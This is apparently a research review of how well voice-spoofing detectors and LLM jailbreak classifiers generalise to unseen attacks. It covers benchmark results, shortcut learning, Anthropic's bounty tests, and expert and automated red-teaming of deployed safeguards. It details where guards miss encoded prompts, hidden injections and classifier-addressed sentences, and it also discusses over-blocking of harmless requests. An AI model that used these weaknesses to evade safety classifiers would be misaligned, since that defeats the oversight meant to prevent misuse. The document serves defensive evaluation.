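Tests confirm that cloned voices can fool commercial services. Nguyen and colleagues cite the original FOICE study, in which voices generated from photographs passed WeChat Voiceprint, the voice login of the Chinese messaging service, about 30% of the time for an average victim. When several attempts were allowed, overall success was close to 100%. This is roughly what we would expect if attempts were independent, since ten attempts with a 30% chance each give a 97% chance of at least one success. A limit on failed attempts could therefore protect customers more quickly than a new detector.

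The same study's attacks also got past Microsoft Azure's speaker verification. The figures are for each service as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether a spoofing detector was running or, if one was, which attacks it had been trained on. They also come from researchers' tests. Together with the high acceptance rates for voices cloned with free software, they show that the attack is practical, but not how often criminals use it.

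No bank or regulator appears to publish the figures that would answer this question: how many cloned voices reach telephone authentication, how many pass it, and how soon the detector changes after a new attack. Counts of reported fraud would not be enough, because a bank may never learn that a successful caller was synthetic, and many voice-cloning frauds target a relative or an employee on calls that no detector screens.

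How quickly vendors update deployed voice detectors is just as poorly documented. Wang and colleagues warn that detectors trained "only a few months ago" could fail on newer synthesis, but they do not measure how quickly this happens. The monthly Podonos results suggest that vendors can improve a detector within months, but they do not show when, or whether, customers receive the new version.

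## Do jailbreak classifiers recognise kinds of attack they were not trained on?

Jailbreak classifiers usually catch fewer attacks when the attacks differ from their training data. The loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half of their detections. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers run a finished classifier on a fixed set of prompts, and nobody rewrites a prompt after it fails. ASVspoof tests voice-spoofing detectors in a similar way. Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers mainly against people who keep rewriting their prompts, so those results measure how well the classifiers resist persistent attackers rather than whether they recognise new kinds of attack.

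Most of these tests record only whether the classifier flags a prompt, not whether the language model would have answered it, so their miss rates are not attack success rates.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers often test a classifier by cross-validation. They pool all their datasets, split the pool at random into five parts, and test the classifier on each part after training it on only the other four. The test prompts then come from the same datasets as the training prompts, so a classifier can do well by recognising the dataset instead of the attack. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) points out that this is easy when a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless prompts. For example, the emails in the Enron collection are all harmless, so a classifier that recognises their format gets them right without looking for an attack.

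Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage:

1. Set aside one entire dataset.
2. Train a classifier on all the others.
3. Score the prompts in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat with a new classifier for each dataset, then pool the scores.

Fomin applied this to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The prompts included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes, such as an email. The classifiers were simple probes on the activations of four open language models. The main measure was AUC, also called AUROC, which shows how well the scores rank attacks above harmless prompts.

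The AUC was above 0.99 for all four models in cross-validation, but 8.0 to 16.5 points lower in leave-one-dataset-out testing. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.996 to 0.912, so the probe ranked a harmless prompt above an attack in about one pair in 11, instead of one in 250.

Part of this drop may come from pooling scores across datasets, because each dataset's scores come from a different probe and the probes need not use the same scale. But accuracy also fell at a fixed threshold, which a deployed classifier needs. On the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was 1 to 25 points lower when Fomin left all of the tested dataset out of training.

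The size of the loss was hard to predict. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none. The Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in one collection but 43% in another.

Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of training. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Accuracy on jailbreaks hardly changed, from 70.8% to 69.8%, so jailbreaks from a new dataset were almost as hard to classify as jailbreaks from a new category.

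### How much do shortcuts explain?

To find out which cues the classifiers used, Fomin broke the activations of two models into a much larger set of features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. A classifier gives each feature j a weight, w_j. Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset i in turn and calculated how much of the original weight remained in the worst case:

retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight without dataset i) / w_j

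A feature with a retention near 1 stays useful whichever dataset is removed. Fomin counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, that is, if removing one of the datasets cut its weight by more than half or reversed its sign. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The cutoff is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices gave shares from 14% to 56%.

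These shortcuts may not cause the errors on new datasets. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier, its AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using the features and 89.1% using the raw activations. The worst of the seven results came when Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which made attack detection worse. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps to identify attacks, so a developer can't delete it without weakening detection.

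### Guards that have never seen a jailbreak

A commercial guard has probably trained on most published attacks, and outsiders can rarely check. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guards on about 85,000 conversations that contained no jailbreaks. To check for overlap, they had a language model search samples of the training data for the kinds of failure in the test sets. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives. This test is the closest in design to ASVspoof of those described here.

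With its threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard built on the open model Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but only 46.3% of jailbreaks. This is a harsher test than most commercial guards face, since their developers train them on many known jailbreaks. The result is therefore better evidence of how guards handle a wholly new type of attack than of how commercial guards handle known ones.

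Feng and colleagues then added two anomaly detectors. One measures how improbable a conversation is to a language model trained on safe conversations, and the other measures how far the conversation's activations lie from those of the training data. With both, the guard caught 70.0% of jailbreaks, but the share of harmless conversations translated into Swahili that it flagged rose from 0% to 97.8%.

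False alarms on unusual but harmless traffic are fairly easy to fix once developers know about them. With only the activation detector added, the guard flagged 98.4% of the Swahili conversations, and 20 Swahili examples cut this to 7.6%. But developers would have to find each kind of such traffic and collect examples of it.

More varied training data only sometimes helped guards detect a new type of failure. The benchmark contains seven types, including jailbreaks, flattery and deception about the use of software tools. The researchers trained guards on six types and tested them on the seventh. To isolate the effect of variety, they compared each guard with the combined detections of guards trained on only one of the six types each. Training on all six together worked much better for a few of the tested types, such as scheming, but made little difference for most.

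Some detectors seem to perform almost as well on kinds of attack they were not trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes one that looks for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the omitted family, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, however, so the detector may only have had to recognise that goal. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) also reports mostly small losses, but for new harmful goals rather than new methods of attack.

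*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports average AUROCs of 0.968 to 0.982 for a detector trained without attack-specific data. The detector protects models that process images as well as text. These are good results, but the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had a similar average AUROC and missed most attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

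Another approach is to look for new attack methods across a series of prompts rather than judging each prompt alone. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tested two such monitors, which recognised 45.8% and 64.8% of unseen attack sources. When either was added to an existing detector, the share of otherwise successful jailbreaks that were stopped rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The monitors work on streams of attack prompts, so they don't solve the problem of finding a few attacks among many harmless requests. They would also be of little use against an attacker whose first attempt works.

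### Ten guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten open guard models, which are language models that classify prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points, which Young describes as the best generalisation.

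These accuracy figures exaggerate some of the losses, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that allows nearly everything gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy is lower on the new set even if it is equally bad at catching attacks in both sets.

Young also reports each guard's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which is enough for a rough correction. The last two columns below are estimates based on the assumption that each guard did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates for new prompts change by at most about seven points.

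| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

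The losses of the three most accurate guards are real, but most of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop comes from the different mix of prompts, since it missed about four in five attacks in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the attacks in both sets, so its small loss is poor evidence that it generalises well.

That guard wrongly allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, so its other failures, on more than a third of harmful prompts, must have been cases where it gave no readable verdict. Young found that it sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A developer could block any prompt that gets no readable verdict, which would make this guard safer but probably more annoying to use.

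The small number of new prompts can't explain a fall of 60 points, since the margin of error is about 8 points. But that margin is calculated as if the prompts were independent, and many resemble one another. Of the 145 prompts, 47 present a harmful request as research and 28 as business. They were also written for the study, possibly in styles that its author expected to work. The result is convincing for those styles but is a much weaker estimate of the fall for new attacks in general.

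Leaked test data may explain part of the difference. Some of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, so guard developers could easily have trained on them. Young suspects this but can't prove it. A leak is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the guards also misclassified many public prompts. On average, the ten guards were wrong on 57% of the jailbreaks collected from the internet, but on only 9% to 28% of the prompts in each category of JailbreakBench, a newer public benchmark.

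JailbreakBench prompts are openly harmful requests, while the new prompts often sound like ordinary professional ones, so they may be harder to detect, not just unfamiliar. For speech, Müller and colleagues separated these two explanations by retraining detectors on the new data, but nobody has done this with Young's prompts.

### General-purpose models as guards

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a prompt is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports the results of BELLS, a 2025 benchmark from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA. BELLS contains 990 direct questions, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions rewritten with three families of jailbreaks. General-purpose models such as Claude 3.5 and Grok 2, asked only to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, scored higher than all the specialised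 guards tested.

Some of the specialised guards reacted to the style of a jailbreak instead of its content. They flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came in a jailbreak template, but often allowed plain questions about making a bomb. LLM Guard, an open-source product, did well on jailbreaks that another language model had written and refined, but caught none of the prompts in simple text encodings.

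The comparison is somewhat unfair to products such as LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which are designed to detect jailbreaks or injections, not harmful questions in general. Missing direct questions therefore does not show that they fail to generalise. Their failure on encoded text is better evidence, because they are meant to recognise disguised requests. The benchmark's overall score also excludes harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so flagging the hot chocolate recipe does not lower a guard's score.

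The tests, run in January and February 2025, covered only a few guards, and every general-purpose model in them is now obsolete. The advantage of general-purpose models still makes sense, because judging whether a disguised request is harmful requires understanding it.

Using a general model as the detector still means trading off catching more attacks against flagging fewer harmless prompts. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four different instructions to look for hidden injections. Depending on the instruction, it caught between 11% and 93% of the injections and flagged between 0.5% and 18.9% of the harmless prompts. The instruction that led it to catch the most injections also led it to flag the most harmless prompts.

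### Fixed thresholds and blocked harmless prompts

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three released detectors so that each flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then tested them on other collections without changing the thresholds. The detectors missed only 1% to 14% of jailbreaks, which probably resembled their training data. They missed 69% to 97% of injections that were hidden in documents and told the model to do something other than its task, such as translate its answer.

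Along with their good jailbreak results, the two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 wrongly flagged 17% and 20% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak collection, far above the intended 1%. The third detector, from ProtectAI, stayed close to its target, at 1.3%.

Biswas emphasises the detectors' near-certainty when they missed attacks, which they gave an average attack probability of 1% or less. Such a low average was nearly inevitable, because the thresholds lay between 0.004 and 0.028 and a missed attack therefore had to score below 0.028.

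Biswas's other warning, about calibration error, is more useful. Calibration error measures how far a detector's scores differ from the actual share of attacks among prompts with those scores. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 was tested on 778 harmless documents and 60 attacks containing hidden scams or misinformation. Its error was 0.907 on the attacks but only 0.062 overall, because most of the documents were harmless. A developer who checked only the overall figure would wrongly conclude that the scores were reliable probabilities.

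Moving the threshold can fix some of these failures. Biswas also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, as a judge. It missed 80.5% of the task-changing injections, but its AUROC on them was 0.909, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. ProtectAI's detector had an AUROC of 0.424 on the same attacks, which is worse than guessing and can't be fixed by moving the threshold. ASVspoof 5 had the same two kinds of failure, with some scores on the wrong scale and some fakes scoring above genuine speech.

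Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that adjusting the threshold could not solve over-blocking either. On test data like its training data, their best prompt-injection detector had an F1 score of 0.988. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. The detector flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security, system instructions and similar subjects. Even at the threshold that flagged the fewest of these 872 prompts while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above, it still flagged 22.6% of them on average.

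Shire and Kim chose the topics of the 872 prompts to make them difficult, so the 31% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. It is most relevant to people who write about attacks for work, such as security staff. Vocabulary is part of the cause, since a simple list of suspicious words and patterns caught only 3.5% of attacks but flagged 23% of a larger set of similar harmless prompts.

Adding harmless security prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts that Shire and Kim had written themselves, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. They did not try training on examples from those collections, which might have worked better.

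Training data that helps a detector catch one kind of attack can also make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues changed the example prompts that some detectors compare new prompts with, and found that improving coverage of one jailbreak family could reduce coverage of others. Some speech detectors likewise got worse at catching an older type of fake after researchers retrained them on voices generated from photographs.

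### Which results resemble those in speech?

Jailbreak classifiers and spoofing detectors both do much better on new examples from familiar datasets than on data from other sources. Both also have trouble with unfamiliar harmless input, such as security-related prompts for the classifiers and, in the 2021 deepfake challenge, genuine speakers from new sources for the detectors. In both fields, an attack's sophistication doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to detect. LLM Guard caught elaborate machine-written jailbreaks but missed simple encodings. Similarly, speech detectors in 2024 caught modern voice cloning but missed speech assembled from recorded fragments.

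The evidence that detectors rely on shortcuts is stronger for speech than for jailbreaks. Changing the silence in a recording raised the error rate of speech detectors, whereas removing Fomin's shortcut features had almost no effect. Jailbreak classifiers could rely on dataset cues, but nobody has established how many of their errors on new data this causes.

A guard built from a language model also has a weakness not found in the speech results, because it can follow instructions in the text it is supposed to judge. Biswas took about 210 malicious inputs and added a sentence addressed to the classifier. The share that the Qwen judge missed rose from 71% to 81%, but two conventional detectors caught far more of the attacks with the sentence added.

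We can't tell whether jailbreak classifiers or voice spoofing detectors lose more performance on unseen attacks, because the two fields report different measures that can't be converted into one another without the underlying scores.

The jailbreak tests also cover too short a period to show a trend. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides a dated set of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, so researchers can train a classifier on earlier attacks and test it on later ones. But all its prompts come from February to December 2023, while the ASVspoof challenges span nine years.

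## What happens when people try to break a deployed jailbreak classifier?

By the end of 2025, expert testers had found a way past the safeguards of every language model they examined, although the best-protected models took them hours, while earlier ones had taken minutes. Some tests in 2026 ended without a serious break, but a small test can easily miss one. The fullest record comes from Anthropic, which has paid outsiders to attack successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers and has published the numbers of attempts and breaks. These attackers could learn from each failure and try again, which tests on fixed prompts don't allow.

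### How Anthropic trains the classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, begin by writing a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. Some rules describe content to block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals. Others describe related but harmless content, such as high-school chemistry, so that the classifier learns where the boundary lies. Training then has four steps:

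1. A language model without safety training writes prompts and replies for every category in the constitution, and another model removes any refusals.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and composes new attacks on the same topics.
4. The researchers fine-tune a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones, adding a pool of ordinary text to limit false alarms.

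A developer can therefore train a classifier before anyone attacks it, and can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating more data. The weakness is that the synthetic attacks come from jailbreaks and rewriting methods the developer already knows. Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved with larger models, more data and more ways of rewriting the examples. Some of what the classifiers learned carried over to new attacks, since they blocked about 95% of attempts in a test that included methods left out of training.

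### Reading the whole exchange cheaply

In the original design, one classifier read the prompt and another read the reply by itself. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past both, so they switched to the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. It uses about 50% more compute than the old pair, so the production version of January 2026 puts a lightweight probe in front of it.

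For each token t, the probe takes the model's activations a_t from all of its layers and calculates a score:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. A single odd token could score high by chance, so the researchers average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training.

Their training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge a reply before it is complete. A harmful reply and a harmless one may open with the same innocent sentences. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to rate such an opening as half harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the error at each token by a weight:

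weight of token t = exp(z̄_t) / (sum of exp(z̄) over all tokens)

Here z̄_t is the averaged score. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so training does not penalise it for scoring an innocent opening as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, because in a system that checks replies as they appear, one alarm can cut off the rest of the reply.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two results:

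final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a December 2025 trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, while the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Only about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal. The probe can therefore escalate exchanges on weak evidence, since most of its false alarms use only a little more computation and users never notice them.

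The combination also catches more attacks than either part alone, because the probe and the larger classifier make different mistakes. On a fixed collection of red-team exchanges, their rankings of the attempts agreed less than the rankings of two separate classifiers did. Fusing spoofing detectors also works best when the detectors make different mistakes.

### The bounty and the public demonstration of 2025

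Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants knew the general design of the defence and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

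None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that standard. When the researchers required full detail, no participant answered more than six, even counting all of that person's reports together.

An attacker's partial success matters less if a dangerous project needs many correct steps. Suppose it has ten, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each. The chance of getting help with all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model that gives the attacker some credit for partial information, and conclude that the classifiers could reduce the danger by several orders of magnitude. Their estimate probably overstates the protection, because it treats the steps as independent and ignores what an attacker can learn elsewhere.

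The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, so its resistance to attack is a poor guide to what a usable classifier can do. One report appeared to answer all ten questions, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the classifier, although an attacker would still have received the text.

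Other results probably looked worse than they were. Many of the highest-scoring reports relied on long, general answers that happened to contain items on the grader's list. Sharma and colleagues consider these answers much less useful to an attacker than an unguarded model's answers.

The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and covered only chemical weapons. It probably used the improved classifiers, which raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic, 339 people passed at least one of the eight questions. Together they had more than 300,000 chat interactions and spent about 3,700 hours.

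Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total. The five-day delay is by itself weak evidence of how hard the task was, because Anthropic announced the first prizes only on the third day.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, it could update them and investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them. But a real attacker has more than a week and no reason to report a success.

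### Serious breaks per thousand attempts

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs, again by paying people to attack them. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Design | Model it guarded | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% Poisson interval |
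|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production version with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

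The production version has the lowest rate, and it needs only 3.5% as much computation as the separate classifiers. But one vulnerability is very little to base a rate on. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate of λ per thousand queries, the chance of finding k of them in n thousand queries follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

With n = 198 and a rate of 0.028, testers would find 5.6 vulnerabilities on average but would still have a 2.5% chance of finding one or none, so 0.028 is the upper end of the interval for the production version. The lower end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of finding at least one. This interval overlaps most of the interval for the separate classifiers.

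Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison of the designs is better. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities across the two designs, and the production version received 22% of the queries. If both designs were equally easy to break, the production version would account for at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The data therefore favour the production version but are far from conclusive.

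There is stronger evidence that reading whole exchanges helps. The three later designs all do this, and together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.0081 per thousand, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. A difference at least this large in their favour would arise by chance only about 4.5% of the time, though this figure deserves some caution because the designs were pooled after the results were known.

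All these figures also understate the uncertainty. The Poisson formula treats queries as independent, but one participant may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and one weakness can lead to several successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants whom the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time, to exclude those using the access for other purposes. A participant who learned to avoid the classifiers could therefore drop out of the count.

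### What changed between the tests

Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the two-stage and production versions. It raised the top reward to $35,000, added bonuses for more detailed answers, and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Participants got free access to the guarded model, sample questions, and the marking schemes for those questions. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the later versions' low rates more impressive.

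Replacing four of the eight target questions could have made the task easier or harder. In the earlier bounty, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question but only four answered the hardest, so a few new questions can change the result considerably. Lower payments for less universal attacks may also have discouraged people from submitting jailbreaks that answered six or seven questions, which still count as high-risk.

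The guarded models differed as well, but Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because resistance depends mostly on the classifiers. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues supports this view. On a sample of queries from the first bounty, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding both classifiers cut the success rate to 0.5%. But the experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may contribute more to their own defence.

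### How long a jailbreak takes to find

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, but the person who found it reported only 30 hours of work. The total includes the hours of everyone who failed, so it is the better guide to how much testing a company must pay for to find a weakness. The 30 hours are closer to the time a skilled attacker who succeeds would spend.

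Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest "minimum discovery time" of the four designs. This is weak evidence of progress, because the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time even if the difficulty stays the same. The two-stage version averaged 33 hours, slightly longer than the production version's only result.

No participant attacking the production version found a universal jailbreak in the strict sense, meaning one that got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Participants had found four for the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. But the production version received only 198,000 queries, compared with 695,000 for the separate classifiers. At the separate classifiers' rate, that many queries would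 yield 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about 32% of the time.

Tests of the two-stage version show that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks. Bounty participants made 569,000 queries, but none found a jailbreak that produced answers to all eight questions about as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues add in a note that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this version, with "substantial effort and automated tools". They do not say how many the experts found or how many hours it took. The claim that nobody found one for the production version rests on the bounty, so it does not rule out that better-equipped attackers could find one.

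### Jailbreaks that weaken the model's answers

An attacker who gets past a classifier may receive a worse answer, because disguising a request or a reply makes the task harder for the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, using the format each of two jailbreaks requires. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

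Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the loss is greater than it looks. The model scored 49 points above guessing without a jailbreak, but kept about 15% of that margin under one attack and about half under the other. A model that makes so many errors is a dangerous source of instructions for somebody who cannot check the answers.

These figures cover only two attacks on one older model. Cunningham and colleagues are more worried about the difference between the two results, because it suggests attackers can find jailbreaks that do less damage to the model's performance. The makers of one tuned speech attack in ASVspoof 5 recovered most of a similar loss with a further adjustment. A more capable model may also remain dangerous after losing half its advantage over guessing, so developers can't count on this protection to last.

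### Expert tests by the AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the safeguards of leading models for several developers. Its testers broke every system they tried. However, they needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, puts the times at about 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one.

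The 40-fold increase comes from comparing two models, so it is not a growth rate and doesn't justify predictions about later models. It also applies only to certain kinds of request. Davies reports that on one model, a jailbreak took about 5 hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer who protects a model well against misuse in one subject may leave it almost as exposed as before in others.

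More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. According to Davies, resistance improved because developers invested in safeguards such as separate classifiers. Models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

An ordinary attacker might need much longer than the institute's experts. For its tests of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the experts unreleased prototypes, versions of the model without some of its safeguards, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that they could examine others separately. But once someone finds a working jailbreak and shares it, other people can use it with almost no time or skill.

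In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes hours of human work a less useful measure of how hard a system is to break, and the research organisation FAR.AI has measured money instead. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

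A model that "held" resisted that test at that level of effort, but it could still fail against a different or more sustained attack. The difference between the models is still striking, because FAR.AI tested all four under the same conditions. Google has deployed activation probes in Gemini models, so if Gemini 3.1 Pro had them, they were not enough to protect it. How well a probe protects a model depends on what the probe covers, where its developer sets the threshold, and what happens after it raises an alarm.

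### Results for the models of 2026

OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that read the model's activations to detect cyber abuse. It then concentrated on the model's own refusals in the successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures appear to measure the model's refusals rather than the whole system. The complete GPT-5.6 Sol product withstood FAR.AI's test a few weeks after its release, although the model on its own failed to stop two-fifths of the attacks in OpenAI's tests. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that the outer layers stop many attacks that the model would answer.

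Anthropic relies on classifiers in much the same way for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. When they detect certain requests, mainly about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards as deliberately cautious and reports that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that the production classifiers flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many queries and the new safeguards cover more subjects.

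Before the release, Anthropic ran another public bounty. SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak and two jailbreaks that worked only for specific, fairly simple tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. The security company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with Claude Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards, and failed.

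The public bounty was about half the size of the test of the production classifiers. If testers found universal jailbreaks at the same rate as for the separate classifiers, there would be a better than even chance of finding none in 100,000 attempts. The comparison is rough because the bounties covered different subjects and may have defined success differently. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in a test of this size is limited evidence that Fable 5 was harder to break than Anthropic's earlier systems.

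Public access to Fable 5 ended on 12 June, three days after its release, following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the model's system card. A jailbreak technique had prompted the controls, as Poireault reported. So within days of the release, if not before it, somebody had found a jailbreak that alarmed the US government.

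For Fable 5.1, the next version, Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Because the model was better at cyber tasks, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than it might have otherwise, and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. How much the lack of evidence tells us depends on how good the search was, and a recent search, the Fable 5 bounty, missed something important.

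### How long repairs take

The jailbreak repair with the clearest dates also involved Fable 5. The technique must have worked by 12 June, and Anthropic restored access around 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique. By that measure, the repair took at least 19 days, and at most about 22 if the attack dates from after the release.

The engineering may have been much quicker, since Anthropic also had to satisfy the government before restoring access. Attackers had only about three days to use the technique on the public model, because it was offline for most of the delay. Withdrawing a model limits the damage from a slow repair, but it also cuts off every legitimate user, so a company is unlikely to do this for each new jailbreak.

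Even if a classifier blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The repair therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic notices and stops accounts that keep failing.

Repairing a whole class of weaknesses takes longer. Participants in the February 2025 demonstration had already succeeded with disguised replies, and Anthropic built the exchange classifier to address that problem. The production version was running on real traffic by December 2025, ten months later. Anthropic had tested simpler exchange classifiers before then, so ten months is an upper limit on how long it took to develop a remedy.

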